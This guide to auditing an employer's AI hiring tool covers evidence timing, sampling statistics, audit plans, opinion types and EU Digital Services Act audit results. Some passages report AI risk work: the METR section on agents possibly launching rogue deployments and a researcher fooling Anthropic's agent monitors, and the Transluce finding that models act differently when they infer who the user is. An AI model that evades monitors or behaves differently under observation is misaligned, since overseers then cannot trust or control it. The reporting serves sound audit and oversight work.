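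The auditor writes 50 notes that contain the problem, plants them in a test copy of the data, and counts how many the model finds. This takes less time than re-reading hundreds of notes. A low score is a clear warning, but a high score is weaker evidence. People tend to plant obvious cases, so the model might find 45 of the 50 and still miss almost half the real ones.

The auditor gives the same notes to a second model from another developer, and people read every note on which the two models disagree. This also avoids relying entirely on a model whose developer has an interest in the result, so at the employer, at least one of the two models should come from a company other than the vendor. People should also re-read some of the notes that both models passed, because the models may have learned from much of the same text and may miss the same problems.

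The auditor should also have the model give the record number and quote the exact words that support each finding. A simple program can then check whether those words appear in that record. This catches invented quotations, but not real ones that the model has misunderstood.

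## What can be produced in 90 days and what cannot

With more people or AI agents, an auditor can review more evidence in 90 days, but a monthly control will still run at most three times. Before drawing up a timetable, it helps to sort the evidence by how it is produced, because that determines whether extra effort can produce it sooner.

| How the evidence arises | Examples at the employer | Time needed | What extra staff can do |
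|---|---|---|---|
| It is already on file | Approvals, review logs, the email provider's delivery log | Days or weeks, mostly for finding and exporting it | Speed it up |
| A new test produces it | Re-judged rejections, invented applications, a deliberately triggered alert | Hours to weeks | Speed it up |
| A control produces it by running | A monthly check of who can change the rejection threshold | As long as the control's own cycle | Nothing |
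| Only a record made at the time can supply it | The text that the old model received on 14 January | None, because it either exists or doesn't | Very little |

The same fact can belong in different rows at different companies. For example, the score that the tool gave an applicant in January is on file if the employer logged it. If not, nobody can rerun the tool to get it, because the vendor retired that model on 1 February. Sometimes an outsider has kept a copy, so before giving up on a record, the auditor should ask others who may have one, such as the email provider, the vendor and the applicant.

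Lost records limit what the auditor can conclude, but they don't delay the audit, since there is nothing to wait for. The audit's minimum length depends on the controls that still have to run.

### How often a control can run in 90 days

Suppose the employer introduces several new controls on 1 March, and every run succeeds. After *n* clean runs, the highest failure rate that the auditor can't rule out with 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), the same formula used earlier for the recruiters' reviews.

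| Control | Runs in 90 days | Failure rate the auditor can't rule out | Runs before the 15 May cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 90 | up to 3.3% | 75 |
| Weekly | about 13 | up to 21% | 10 |
| Monthly | 3 | up to 63% | 2 |
| Quarterly | about 1 | up to 95% | 1 at most |

A monthly control runs only three times in 90 days, and one that failed half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of working all three times. The auditor knows what happened in those three runs, and can assess whether the control is well designed and the person doing it seems competent. That may be enough for a reader who wants to know about those three months, but it is poor evidence that the control will keep working after the auditor leaves.

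Even these counts assume that the control was ready on the first day. If the employer needs three weeks to design a weekly check, the check will run only seven times before the cut-off.

Frequent controls produce evidence much faster. Recruiters handle about 110 recommended rejections a day, so two weeks of logging would give the auditor more than 1,500 reviews to examine. Controls that respond to events are less predictable, because an incident procedure produces no records if there are no incidents. The auditor can stage an incident, which shows that staff can follow the procedure when tested.

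### Why a backdated document is worse than a gap

A manager who discovers in April that nobody approved a November change may be tempted to write a backdated approval. If the manager leaves the approval missing, the employer has one exception among nine changes, and the auditor can still rely on the other eight approvals.

If the auditor finds out that the manager invented the document, those eight approvals and everything else the manager supplied are also in doubt. The auditor then has to confirm all of it from other sources, probably with only a few weeks left. If the auditor doesn't find out, readers of the report will believe that a control worked when it didn't, and the employer will have less reason to fix it.

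The manager can instead write a note, dated April, saying what they remember about the November decision. The note is weak evidence, but it doesn't mislead anyone, and the auditor can look for emails from November that support it.

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) applies the same reasoning to the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, and argues that oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records.

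### A plan from 1 March to 30 May

The employer in the example has logs for the whole audit period, so most of its evidence is on file or can be obtained through new tests. Sending the first evidence request and suspending log deletion should both happen in February.

| Dates | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 March | Confirm the scope and chase the first requests | A list of records that don't exist |
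| 1–19 March | Extract data and match it across systems | A complete list of recommended rejections |
| 8–21 March | Walk through one case for each claim, with the people who handled it | Known weaknesses in the design, such as the bulk-confirmation button |
| 22 March–18 April | Check control samples: 59 reviews and all nine changes | Exceptions to investigate |
| 22 March–2 May | Test outputs: re-judge 400 rejections, submit invented applications, compare groups | Error rates and impact ratios |
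| 12–30 April | Trace the same 59 applications from CV to final decision | Missing or unlinked records |
| 1–15 May | Follow up exceptions and accept late evidence until the cut-off | Agreed facts |
| 16–21 May | Finish the draft | Draft report |
| 22–26 May | The employer corrects factual errors | Written response |
| 27–30 May | Final checks and signature | Report |

Walkthroughs come before sampling because the auditor may learn from them that some cases need separate treatment. The auditor should tell the employer about exceptions as they turn up, since a recruiter who has to find an email from October may need a fortnight. The auditor can draft most of the report before the cut-off, apart from the conclusions.

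#### What the longest tasks cost

The hours below rest on rough assumptions, but they show where the work lies.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Re-judging the rejections | 400 cases, two reviewers, 15 minutes each | 200 |
| Additional judgements | 100 applications that the tool advanced, 50 disagreements, 72 rechecks | 80 |
| Extracting and matching data | Two people for two weeks | 140 |
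| Writing the report | Two people for two weeks | 140 |
| Tracing | 59 applications, one hour each | 59 |
| Following up late or missing reviews | 95 cases, half an hour each | 48 |
| Interviews and walkthroughs | 12 meetings, three hours each with notes | 36 |
| Checking approvals | Nine changes, two hours each | 18 |

The extra 80 hours are easy to forget when budgeting. Both reviewers also judge the 100 applications the tool advanced, the third recruiter settles disagreements on a tenth of the 500 cases, and someone rechecks the 12 apparent mistakes and 60 of the others.

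Each of the two main reviewers has 125 hours of work. They will probably get careless if they judge applications all day, so this schedule assumes 25 hours a week. If they start on 22 March, they will finish on 25 April. The third recruiter's work and the rechecks take another week, which leaves 13 days before the cut-off. If the employer can't supply a complete list of recommended rejections by 4 April, the auditor will need more reviewers or a smaller sample. Four reviewers would halve the reviewing time, but they would first have to judge some of the same cases to check that they apply the definition alike.

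Tests that a computer can score are much quicker. The 3,000 coded applications, the 1,000 pairs and the 200 applications run six times each require 6,200 runs in total. At five seconds each, the runs take about nine hours of machine time, though preparing convincing applications takes longer.

The table adds up to about 720 hours, of which the outside recruiters do 280. The remaining 440 would take two auditors a little over six weeks, which leaves them spare time in a 13-week audit. The plan is more likely to fail because of delays in getting information than because the auditors run out of time. For example, a database administrator may be on holiday, or the vendor may take until May to answer a letter.

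### The same 90 days without logs

Suppose the employer kept the applications and its final decisions, but no log of the tool's recommendations, the recruiters' reviews or the changes to the tool. After three weeks of work, it starts logging these on 22 March, which gives the auditor 54 days of records before the cut-off.

| Claim | Evidence for September to February | What the employer can still try to show |
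|---|---|---|
| Review | The email provider's log shows when rejections went out, but nothing shows who had opened the applications | A recruiter reviewed every recommended rejection from 22 March to 14 May |
| Changes | Perhaps some emails and vendor notices | A manager approved the changes made since 22 March |
| Outcomes | Final decisions, but not the tool's recommendations | How the current tool treats each group |
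| Tracing | None | The employer can trace any application received since 22 March |

Of the employer's claims, the review claim is the one that can be tested best in 90 days. About 6,000 recommended rejections will pass through the new log, which is a large enough sample. But the recruiters know that an auditor is watching, and the period doesn't include Christmas, so their behaviour in April can't establish what they did in December. The statement on the employer's website gives no dates, so a careless reader could take the auditor's opinion about eight weeks as covering the whole time the tool has been in use.

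At the previous rate of nine changes in six months, the auditor can expect about three in 54 days. The auditor can check all three, but three good approvals would be very weak evidence of how the employer usually handles changes.

For the outcomes claim, the auditor can run the autumn's 30,000 applications through the current tool and calculate the impact ratios, which would take about 42 hours of machine time. This is a useful test of the tool that applicants face now, but it can't show what the earlier model recommended, so the employer has to drop the original claim. The employer could instead make a claim about its own final decisions, which it recorded, but those also reflect what the recruiters did.

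The auditor can reject the tracing claim without records, because the employer said it could show how any applicant's rejection arose and it can't. The recruiters, by contrast, may well have reviewed every application in the autumn, but nobody can show whether they did.

### With 30 days or 12 months

In 30 days, a weekly control runs four times, a monthly one about once and a quarterly one perhaps not at all. If the employer has good logs, an auditor could still match its review and email records, check its nine approvals and assess the design of its controls. Re-judging 400 cases would be difficult because it takes 200 hours. Re-judging 100 would take 50 hours, but if three of the rejections turned out to be wrong, the 95% interval would run from about 1.0% to 8.5%, too wide to show whether the error rate is within the agreed limit of 5%. Limited assurance on the controls, with no conclusion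 about accuracy, would be a more realistic aim.

A 12-month audit helps most where controls run infrequently or logs are missing. A weekly control runs 52 times in a year, which lets the auditor rule out failure rates above 5.6%. With 12 monthly runs that limit is still 22%, and with four quarterly runs it is 53%. The employer without logs could build up six months of records by late September, and the auditor could examine them before the year ended. The auditor would also see the recruiters at their busiest. But the vendor could replace its model several times in a year, and the previous autumn's records would still be missing.

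### How long real assessments took

The plan allows 75 days for gathering evidence and 15 for writing it up. Some recent assessments took about as long in total but divided the time very differently.

#### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The evidence window ran from 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the report on 19 May, 92 days after the window opened.

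Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR also asked for non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored them, and how quickly they were improving. It combined this with its own experiments, which included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). In a separate collaboration that also contributed to the report, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that monitors its agents, and managed to disable or fool it with modest effort.

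METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. Four weeks was long enough to answer this question because nearly all the evidence was either on file or came from new tests. That would have been too little time to show that a company's monthly controls worked.

The 64 days after the window closed made up 70% of the total. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication. The employer's 15 days look optimistic by comparison. Working with one employer is simpler than working with four AI developers, but the vendor may also want to protect trade secrets. The auditor should show the vendor any passages about its model in April instead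 of waiting for the full draft.

The companies could redact or anonymise their information, and METR disclosed redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. The companies could also withdraw silently until they had approved any disclosures, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR acknowledges that the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability", and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central. But it kept the right to publish the overall report without the companies' approval. Softer terms were presumably necessary to get four competitors to cooperate this quickly.

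#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its next large assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October 2026, or 78 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 person-weeks, and included about 15 interviews. METR published the assessment a week later. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

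*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic gave it access to. The list includes training metrics, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. METR could compare Anthropic's current progress with its progress since March 2024 because the company had already recorded these figures. If it hadn't, an investigation in 2026 could have produced them only by testing whichever old models still existed.

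Even with this access, the answer was imprecise. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, but Bot Mutiny reports that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. The underlying benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable versions of it gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. A longer assessment might have narrowed this range somewhat. But METR explains that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another month with the same data wouldn't necessarily have shown which was right.

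A review can be much lighter than this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but requested no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reading one document closely can expose bad reasoning, but it can't show whether the document's facts are true. METR's shortest recent job, the investigation at OpenAI, took four weeks from agreement on the questions to publication, but it covered a single incident.

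#### Certification under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. Its final draft, ISO's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), has a binding annex on audit time. Certifiers calculate auditor days from the number of people involved in the AI system's life cycle, then apply adjustment factors. The annex also covers multiple sites, remote auditing and later audits.

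An auditor day measures labour, so ten of them could mean two people working for a week or one person working on and off for a month. The starting figure is based on the number of people rather than the number of decisions. At the employer, the result could depend a good deal on whether the certifier counts the recruiters as part of the life cycle. If it counts only the few staff who maintain the tool, the 60,000 applications a year would not raise the starting figure.

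The draft bars certifiers from advising clients on AI management or carrying out clients' internal audits. Certifiers may check whether a client is ready for the certification audit, but they can't use that check to justify shortening the audit. The rule is sensible because a certifier under pressure to finish quickly could otherwise relabel part of the audit as preparation.

iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes a sequence of initial certification, surveillance and recertification. Certificates of this kind normally last three years, with a surveillance audit each year. An organisation that already runs its management system could plausibly get through the initial audit in 90 days. One that starts from nothing also has to carry out an internal audit and a management review first, and the certifier would then see each of them exactly once.

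#### SOC 2 observation periods

Even a three-month observation period for a SOC 2 Type 2 report, starting on 1 March, would end on 31 May, the day after the employer's audit report is due. The employer could get only a Type 1 report, which covers the design of controls, by the deadline. An employer whose controls and logs had been running since September could have a Type 2 report on those six months.

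The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) is also proposing to revise the SOC 2 criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). Companies planning a long observation period should check which version will apply when it ends.

### Automation and quarterly retesting

Software can produce some of the records while people work, so the auditor would not have to look for them later. *Agile V* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) describes a way of developing software in which one AI agent writes the requirements, another builds the product, and a third designs tests from the requirements without seeing the code. Another agent records the reasons for decisions. A person has to approve the scope at the start and the release at the end.

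Koch and Wellbrock tried it on a small project of about 500 lines of code, with eight requirements and 54 tests. The agents produced a requirements specification, a table linking requirements to tests, test results, a risk register and a log of decisions. The engineer wrote six prompts in each of two rounds. Koch and Wellbrock estimate that this was 10 to 50 times cheaper than conventional development.

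The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the conventional estimate of 104 hours comes from a formula, not from a team that did the same job, and Koch and Wellbrock tested their own framework. Only 24 of those hours are for documents, so most of the claimed saving comes from having AI do the engineering. An AI agent's stated reasons for a choice, like any model's, may also not be the real ones. Still, the test results and approvals have correct dates from the start, and nobody has to reconstruct them for an audit.

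**Continuous monitoring** does something similar for controls. If the employer had matched its rejection emails with its review records every night, it would have learned on the morning of 23 December that emails had gone out the day before without reviews, and it might have prevented the second day's failures. In the plan above, the auditor discovers the failures in March.

A nightly check runs 90 times in 90 days, while a monthly one runs three times. The extra runs help with the problem of slow controls only if each run could fail independently, as the formula assumes. If the script confuses two time zones, it will be wrong every night, and 90 clean results will be no better than one. The auditor should put most of the effort into the script, any changes to it during the period and the data it reads. Automation also can't replace a quarterly meeting at which managers are supposed to think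 about the results.

The joint scheme from the accountants' institute AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) includes **scheduled retesting**. Assessors repeat its technical tests each quarter "as risks evolve", in Desai's words. The two organizations announced the scheme in October 2026 and, according to Bramwell (2026) in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

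Quarterly tests are much better than a yearly one, but they still leave gaps. Gomez and colleagues estimated that major frontier releases are about 110 days apart. A model released at a random point in the quarter would go untested for about 46 days, or roughly 40% of the time until its successor appears. The employer makes its own changes more often, about every 20 days, so a quarterly test would miss most of the resulting versions. The employer would do better to rerun a fixed set of, say, 500 applications before every change goes live, and use the quarterly test to look for problems the fixed set doesn't cover.

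### Models that change before the report is out

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report covered the models that existed on 15 July, but METR didn't publish it until 5 November, 113 days later. Anthropic published the system card (a document on a model's capabilities and risks) for Claude Opus 5.5 in between, in about late September according to Mowshowitz, so the review didn't cover the newest model.

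The employer has the same problem within its own audit period. The old model made the recommendations for the first 141 of the 181 days, until the switch on 20 January, and the new model made them for the remaining 40. In a random sample of 400 rejections, only about 88 would come from the new model. If three of those were wrong, the 95% interval for the new model's error rate would be about 1.2% to 9.5%. The overall error rate of 3% therefore mostly reflects the old model, which nobody can use any more.

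The auditor can improve on this without adding to the 200 hours by drawing 200 rejections from each model's period. Six mistakes among the new model's 200 would give an interval of 1.4% to 6.4%. To estimate the rate for the whole period, the auditor would weight each model's rate by the total number of rejections in its period. The auditor has to choose this design before drawing the sample, which is another reason to find out early when the model changed.

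Audit methods also go out of date. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes research in which the non-profit lab Transluce found that frontier models behave differently depending on who they infer the user is. The effects were small on average, but models gave AI lab employees more cautious answers. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had identified the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models. An auditor who still relies on checking the reasoning could therefore miss the behaviour.

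Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, suggests in the same article that auditors should sample a model when it hasn't detected that they are looking. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't help anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, and the employer's auditor uses both approaches, examining real rejections and submitting invented applications.

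Chiodo also argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none, and that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. If so, faster software will shorten audits less than its sellers hope. A frontier developer's auditor still has to find specialists who could earn more building the models, and those specialists still have to interview the developer's staff.

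Rapid model changes are a bigger problem for some audits than for others. METR thinks periodic assessments of a whole company are a much more promising way to judge misalignment risk than assessments of one model at its public release. A company's process for approving releases may stay the same across several models, so an auditor can examine it in May even if the model has changed since January. But the auditor can't carry over the error rate from one model to the next, so the employer should expect to repeat the re-judging after each major model change, which takes 200 hours each time unless the sample is smaller.

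## Reaching an opinion when some evidence is missing

When the employer's auditor stops accepting evidence on 15 May, they have 95 exceptions among 20,000 recommended rejections, an estimated error rate of 3%, and a list of records that never arrived. To form an opinion in the next 15 days, they need to separate known failures from gaps in the evidence and decide which problems are big enough to change the conclusion.

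### Which exceptions matter

A deviation is **material** if it could reasonably change what a reader concludes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for audits of large online platforms, requires auditors to choose a materiality threshold before they start testing and to state it in the report, in numbers or in words. The definition covers deviations "individually or aggregated", so several small failures can be material together.

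Suppose the auditor and the employer agreed in March that the review claim would fail if more than 1% of recommended rejections went out without a prior review. The 95 exceptions are just under 0.5% of those rejections, so their number alone isn't material. If the tool was wrong about these applicants as often as it was about the others, roughly three of the 95 met every requirement the tool checked. But 60 of the exceptions date from 22 and 23 December. At the usual rate of about 110 rejections a day, more than a quarter of the rejections on those two days had no recorded review. The auditor should therefore report the dates as well as the total.

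Counting exceptions is less informative when the population is small. Suppose one of the nine changes to the tool was made without approval. That counts as one exception in nine whether the change corrected a spelling mistake in the instructions, which hardly matters, or raised the rejection threshold from 40 to 50, which may have affected more than a thousand applicants.

Sometimes a second control makes up for the one that failed. For example, a recruitment manager might check each week's rejections and reopen any that nobody had reviewed. If the manager reopened all 60 December cases before New Year, the applicants got a late review instead of none. The claim is still false for them, because the review came after the email, but the failure is less serious. The auditor has to test the manager's check like any other control and confirm that it could have caught this failure. A manager who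 works only from the review log would miss any application not recorded there.

The auditor found 35 failures, all late reviews, but could not tell what happened in the 60 cases without a record, so the report should give the two numbers separately. If it gave only the total of 95, the employer could dismiss the late reviews as a record-keeping problem, and a critic could count the missing records as proven failures.

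### Four kinds of opinion

Financial auditors use four kinds of opinion, which work equally well for AI:

- An **unqualified** opinion states that the organisation met the criteria in all material respects.
- A **qualified** opinion states that it met them except for a described problem, which is material but confined to part of what the auditor examined.
- An **adverse** opinion states that it did not meet them, because the failures are both material and widespread.
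- In a **disclaimer**, the auditor gives no opinion, because the missing evidence could conceal failures that are material and widespread.

| | Confined to one part | Widespread |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a material failure | Qualified | Adverse |
| The auditor could not get material evidence | Qualified | Disclaimer |

When auditors can't get evidence they need, known as a scope limitation, they issue a qualified opinion or a disclaimer. They can't issue an adverse opinion on that basis, because they haven't shown that anyone breached the criteria. A breach can also lead to a qualified opinion, so readers need to check whether the cause was a breach or missing evidence.

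Auditors have to judge whether a problem is widespread, because no formula determines it. Auditors in Illinois will make much the same judgement when they decide whether a developer "substantially complied".

### The employer's opinion in three versions

The employer's auditor gives a separate opinion on each claim, because a single grade would hide the differences between them. In all three versions below, the manager approved all nine changes to the tool. The error rate also passes, because its upper bound is 4.8%, below the 5% limit, under the method the auditor and the employer agreed on in advance.

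| Claim | Full records | No review log for September and October | No decision traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Unqualified | Qualified (could not tell) | Unqualified |
| Changes | Unqualified | Unqualified | Unqualified |
| Outcomes | Unqualified | Unqualified | Disclaimer |
| Accuracy | Unqualified | Unqualified | Disclaimer |
| Tracing | Unqualified | Qualified (failure) | Adverse |

**With full records**, the opinion on the review claim could read:

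> In our opinion, from 1 September to 28 February, in all material respects, a recruiter opened every application that the tool recommended rejecting and recorded a decision before the employer sent the rejection. We treated an exception rate above 1% as material and found 95 exceptions among 20,000 applications (0.5%). In 35 of these, the employer sent the rejection email first. For the other 60, all from 22 and 23 December, the employer has no record of a review.

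"Every application" isn't strictly true, so the opinion is accurate only with the words "in all material respects". A reader may conclude that recruiters normally reviewed applications before rejection throughout the six months, but not that they read them carefully. The employer should also correct the unqualified statement on its website.

**If the log of recruiters' reviews and decisions is missing for September and October**, about 6,700 of the 20,000 recommended rejections have no evidence of a review. Suppose the 95 known exceptions all fall in the other four months, where they make up 0.7%. The opinion becomes:

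> In our opinion, except for the possible effects of the missing log for September and October, in all material respects a recruiter opened every application that the tool recommended rejecting and recorded a decision before the employer sent the rejection. The employer could not provide that log, so we could not determine whether recruiters reviewed about 6,700 rejections in those months.

A reader can rely on the opinion for November to February, but September and October remain unknown. Over all six months, the share of rejections without a prior review could be anywhere from 0.5% to 34%. If the log were missing for five months, a disclaimer of opinion would be more appropriate.

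For the tracing claim, the same gap counts as a failure the auditor found, because the employer can't show the recruiter's decision for a third of the rejections.

**With no decision traces**, suppose the employer never logged what the tool received or recommended, or which version handled each application. It has the recruiters' log, but recruiters also open applications that the tool recommends advancing, so the log doesn't reveal the tool's recommendations. The auditor can still match rejection emails with reviews. The rest of the opinion changes considerably:

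> In our opinion, the employer did not meet its tracing claim. It could not show how the tool handled any of the 59 applications we selected. We express no opinion on the outcomes claim or on the tool's accuracy, because the employer kept no record of the tool's recommendations.

A reader can conclude from the disclaimer that the employer had no records with which to check whether the tool treated every group fairly, but not that the tool was unfair.

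The reason the evidence is missing also matters. If the employer has a log and refuses to hand it over, the auditor should report the refusal and may reasonably trust the employer's other evidence less.

### The Digital Services Act audits

The largest public collection of such opinions on algorithmic systems comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). The act requires a yearly independent audit of platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Auditors examine how these services recommend and remove content, among many other things.

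According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission added ChatGPT, Roblox and Reddit to the list of services in August 2026. A new service's first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies it, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that start. ChatGPT's first report should therefore be complete by about December 2027.

For each obligation, the auditor must reach one of three conclusions with reasonable assurance, which the Commission's regulation defines as "high but not absolute". **Positive** means that the service complied. **Positive with comments** means that it complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the benchmarks the company used. **Negative** means that it did not comply. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Auditors who can't reach reasonable assurance must explain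 why, so in practice a disclaimer is a fourth possibility.

#### Results of the published rounds

The accounting firm KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, compared the first two rounds in KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026):

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
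| Conclusions on single obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

In the 2025 round, 19 services received a negative overall opinion. Stripchat's was positive, Snapchat's was positive with comments, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion. Temu and XNXX.com had not published reports by December 2025. The hardest obligation was to notify people promptly of decisions about content they had reported and tell them how to appeal. On that obligation, 43% of the reports were negative.

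The overall grade is not very informative. If 6% of conclusions are negative and they fall independently, a service with 50 audited obligations would avoid a negative grade only about 5% of the time. "Negative" also covers very different results. In an earlier article, KPMG counted 18 of the 19 first-round reports as negative and noted that they included both qualified and adverse opinions. (The 84% in its later comparison corresponds to 16 reports, so it must have classified two of them differently.)

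The results for single obligations are more informative, but the percentages are calculated only from cases in which auditors reached a conclusion. A company whose auditor declines to judge its most doubtful practices can therefore look better than one whose auditor finds against it.

The third round is still coming out, so there is no full count to compare. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that some documents were not yet public. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and found the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

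This round will also be harder to compare with earlier ones because its scope is wider. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* explains that this round adds a code of conduct on disinformation for the companies that signed it, and that auditors may draw on new guidelines for protecting minors.

#### Skipped obligations

Auditors have often declined to judge obligations that the Commission was already investigating. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) gives the example of Facebook, where the accounting firm EY reached no conclusion on 14 obligations, including the central ones on assessing and reducing risks. EY explained that the investigations might produce significant contrary evidence. It also stated that the company had cooperated fully and imposed no limits on EY's work.

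*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that an industry group of auditors recommends this approach. The group says the Commission may hold relevant evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert thinks auditors also worry about liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

Holznagel finds no legal basis for skipping these obligations, and the auditors' reasoning seems weak because someone else might always have evidence that the auditor lacks. If the company has supplied everything the auditor asked for, the auditor can give an opinion on that evidence and mention the investigation. If the auditor skips these obligations, the public gets no independent opinion where a regulator suspects a problem.

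When FTI Consulting audited X in 2024, it reached negative conclusions on risk management despite an open investigation. It found, for example, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. X then hired another firm, BDO, which withheld conclusions on the obligations under investigation.

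The change of auditor affected the results, though changing auditors isn't improper in itself and some EU rules for other audits require it. KPMG found no negative conclusions on single obligations in X's 2025 report, so part of the fall from 11% to 6% occurred because an auditor declined to judge, not because a company improved. BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, whereas Facebook and Instagram's auditor gave no overall opinion for the same reason. X's negative opinion is hard to explain, because the Commission's regulation requires at least one negative conclusion for a negative overall opinion.

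The audit report published by X (2024) also has a more ordinary scope limitation, as it leaves out obligations with too little evidence to give any assurance. FTI seems too lenient on one of them, X's duty to keep the documents behind its risk assessment. FTI reached no conclusion because it couldn't verify that X had kept the documents. As with the employer's tracing claim, a company that can't produce records it must keep has arguably failed the obligation.

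#### Weak criteria and thin testing

Holznagel also criticises the criteria. For Facebook, EY mostly copied the wording of the law and added the company's own definitions where they existed, such as Facebook's definition of "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours. EY and Meta had agreed in their contract that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation.

The auditors have a partial defence, because the Commission's regulation requires them to base their criteria on information about the company's benchmarks. Holznagel replies that this can't mean accepting the company's reading of the law, since the auditor's job is to assess compliance with the act. The regulation also allows auditors to comment on poor benchmarks, so EY could at least have written that 72 hours was too long if it thought so.

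The reports contain even less about algorithms. In its audit of YouTube, EY wrote that it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems". It explained that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may contain biases. Holznagel points out that these possible flaws are a reason to test the algorithms.

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors handled three algorithm-related duties in the first-round reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. KPMG admitted that it lacked the evidence to determine whether TikTok's recommendation settings had worked throughout the audit period, and gave TikTok a negative result. EY gave YouTube a positive result, writing that it had validated YouTube's method of telling minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but it gave no accuracy figures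 or method. For Meta, "reasonable certainty" about a user's age meant relying on the age the user had stated.

If this pattern is common, auditors who describe their evidence candidly make their clients look worse. Four reports are too few to establish that it is common, and the researchers could see only the public versions. EY may have documented its validation in a confidential annex, but outside readers can't rely on evidence they don't know exists.

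Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create test accounts and observe what the platform shows them. They cite a study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos shown to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", though those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who only compared the explanations with TikTok's documentation could easily miss that they were false.

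A Commission official was more positive about the first round, saying in November 2024 that it was largely a success and that many companies were already correcting themselves (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*). The official added that the Commission was still analysing the reports.

### What the report must disclose

Readers can judge an opinion only if they know how the auditor reached it. The employer's report should disclose:

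- **scope**: the claims, the audit period, the versions of the tool, and the threshold for each claim
- **exclusions**: anything the auditor left out, such as other AI tools the employer uses in hiring
- **access**: what the auditor requested and didn't get, who refused or lost it, and which claims it affects
- **methods**: how the auditor chose each sample, how large it was, and any change of method along the way
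- **results**: the number of exceptions, with failures separate from cases where the auditor could not tell
- **redactions**: the kind of material removed from the public version, and whether the opinion depends on it
- **money**: who appointed and paid the auditor, and any other business between them.

The Commission's regulation requires several of these in DSA reports, including reasons for the sample size and a copy of the contract. Holznagel could learn from the contract that EY had agreed not to interpret the law. Disclosure is still uneven. KPMG found that some reports didn't consistently specify how the auditors had tested each obligation, and KPMG had to infer the overall opinion for three services.

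The report should also state when it stops being valid. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so auditors should list the assumptions behind them and withdraw the conclusions when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, the employer's accuracy result should lapse when the vendor replaces the model.

Much can stay confidential, including recruiters' names and instructions for getting past a security measure. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summarised or redacted version and giving the full report to the board, executives and in some cases regulators. The DSA also lets companies remove sensitive material from the published report, but Holznagel notes that the auditor must still examine it.

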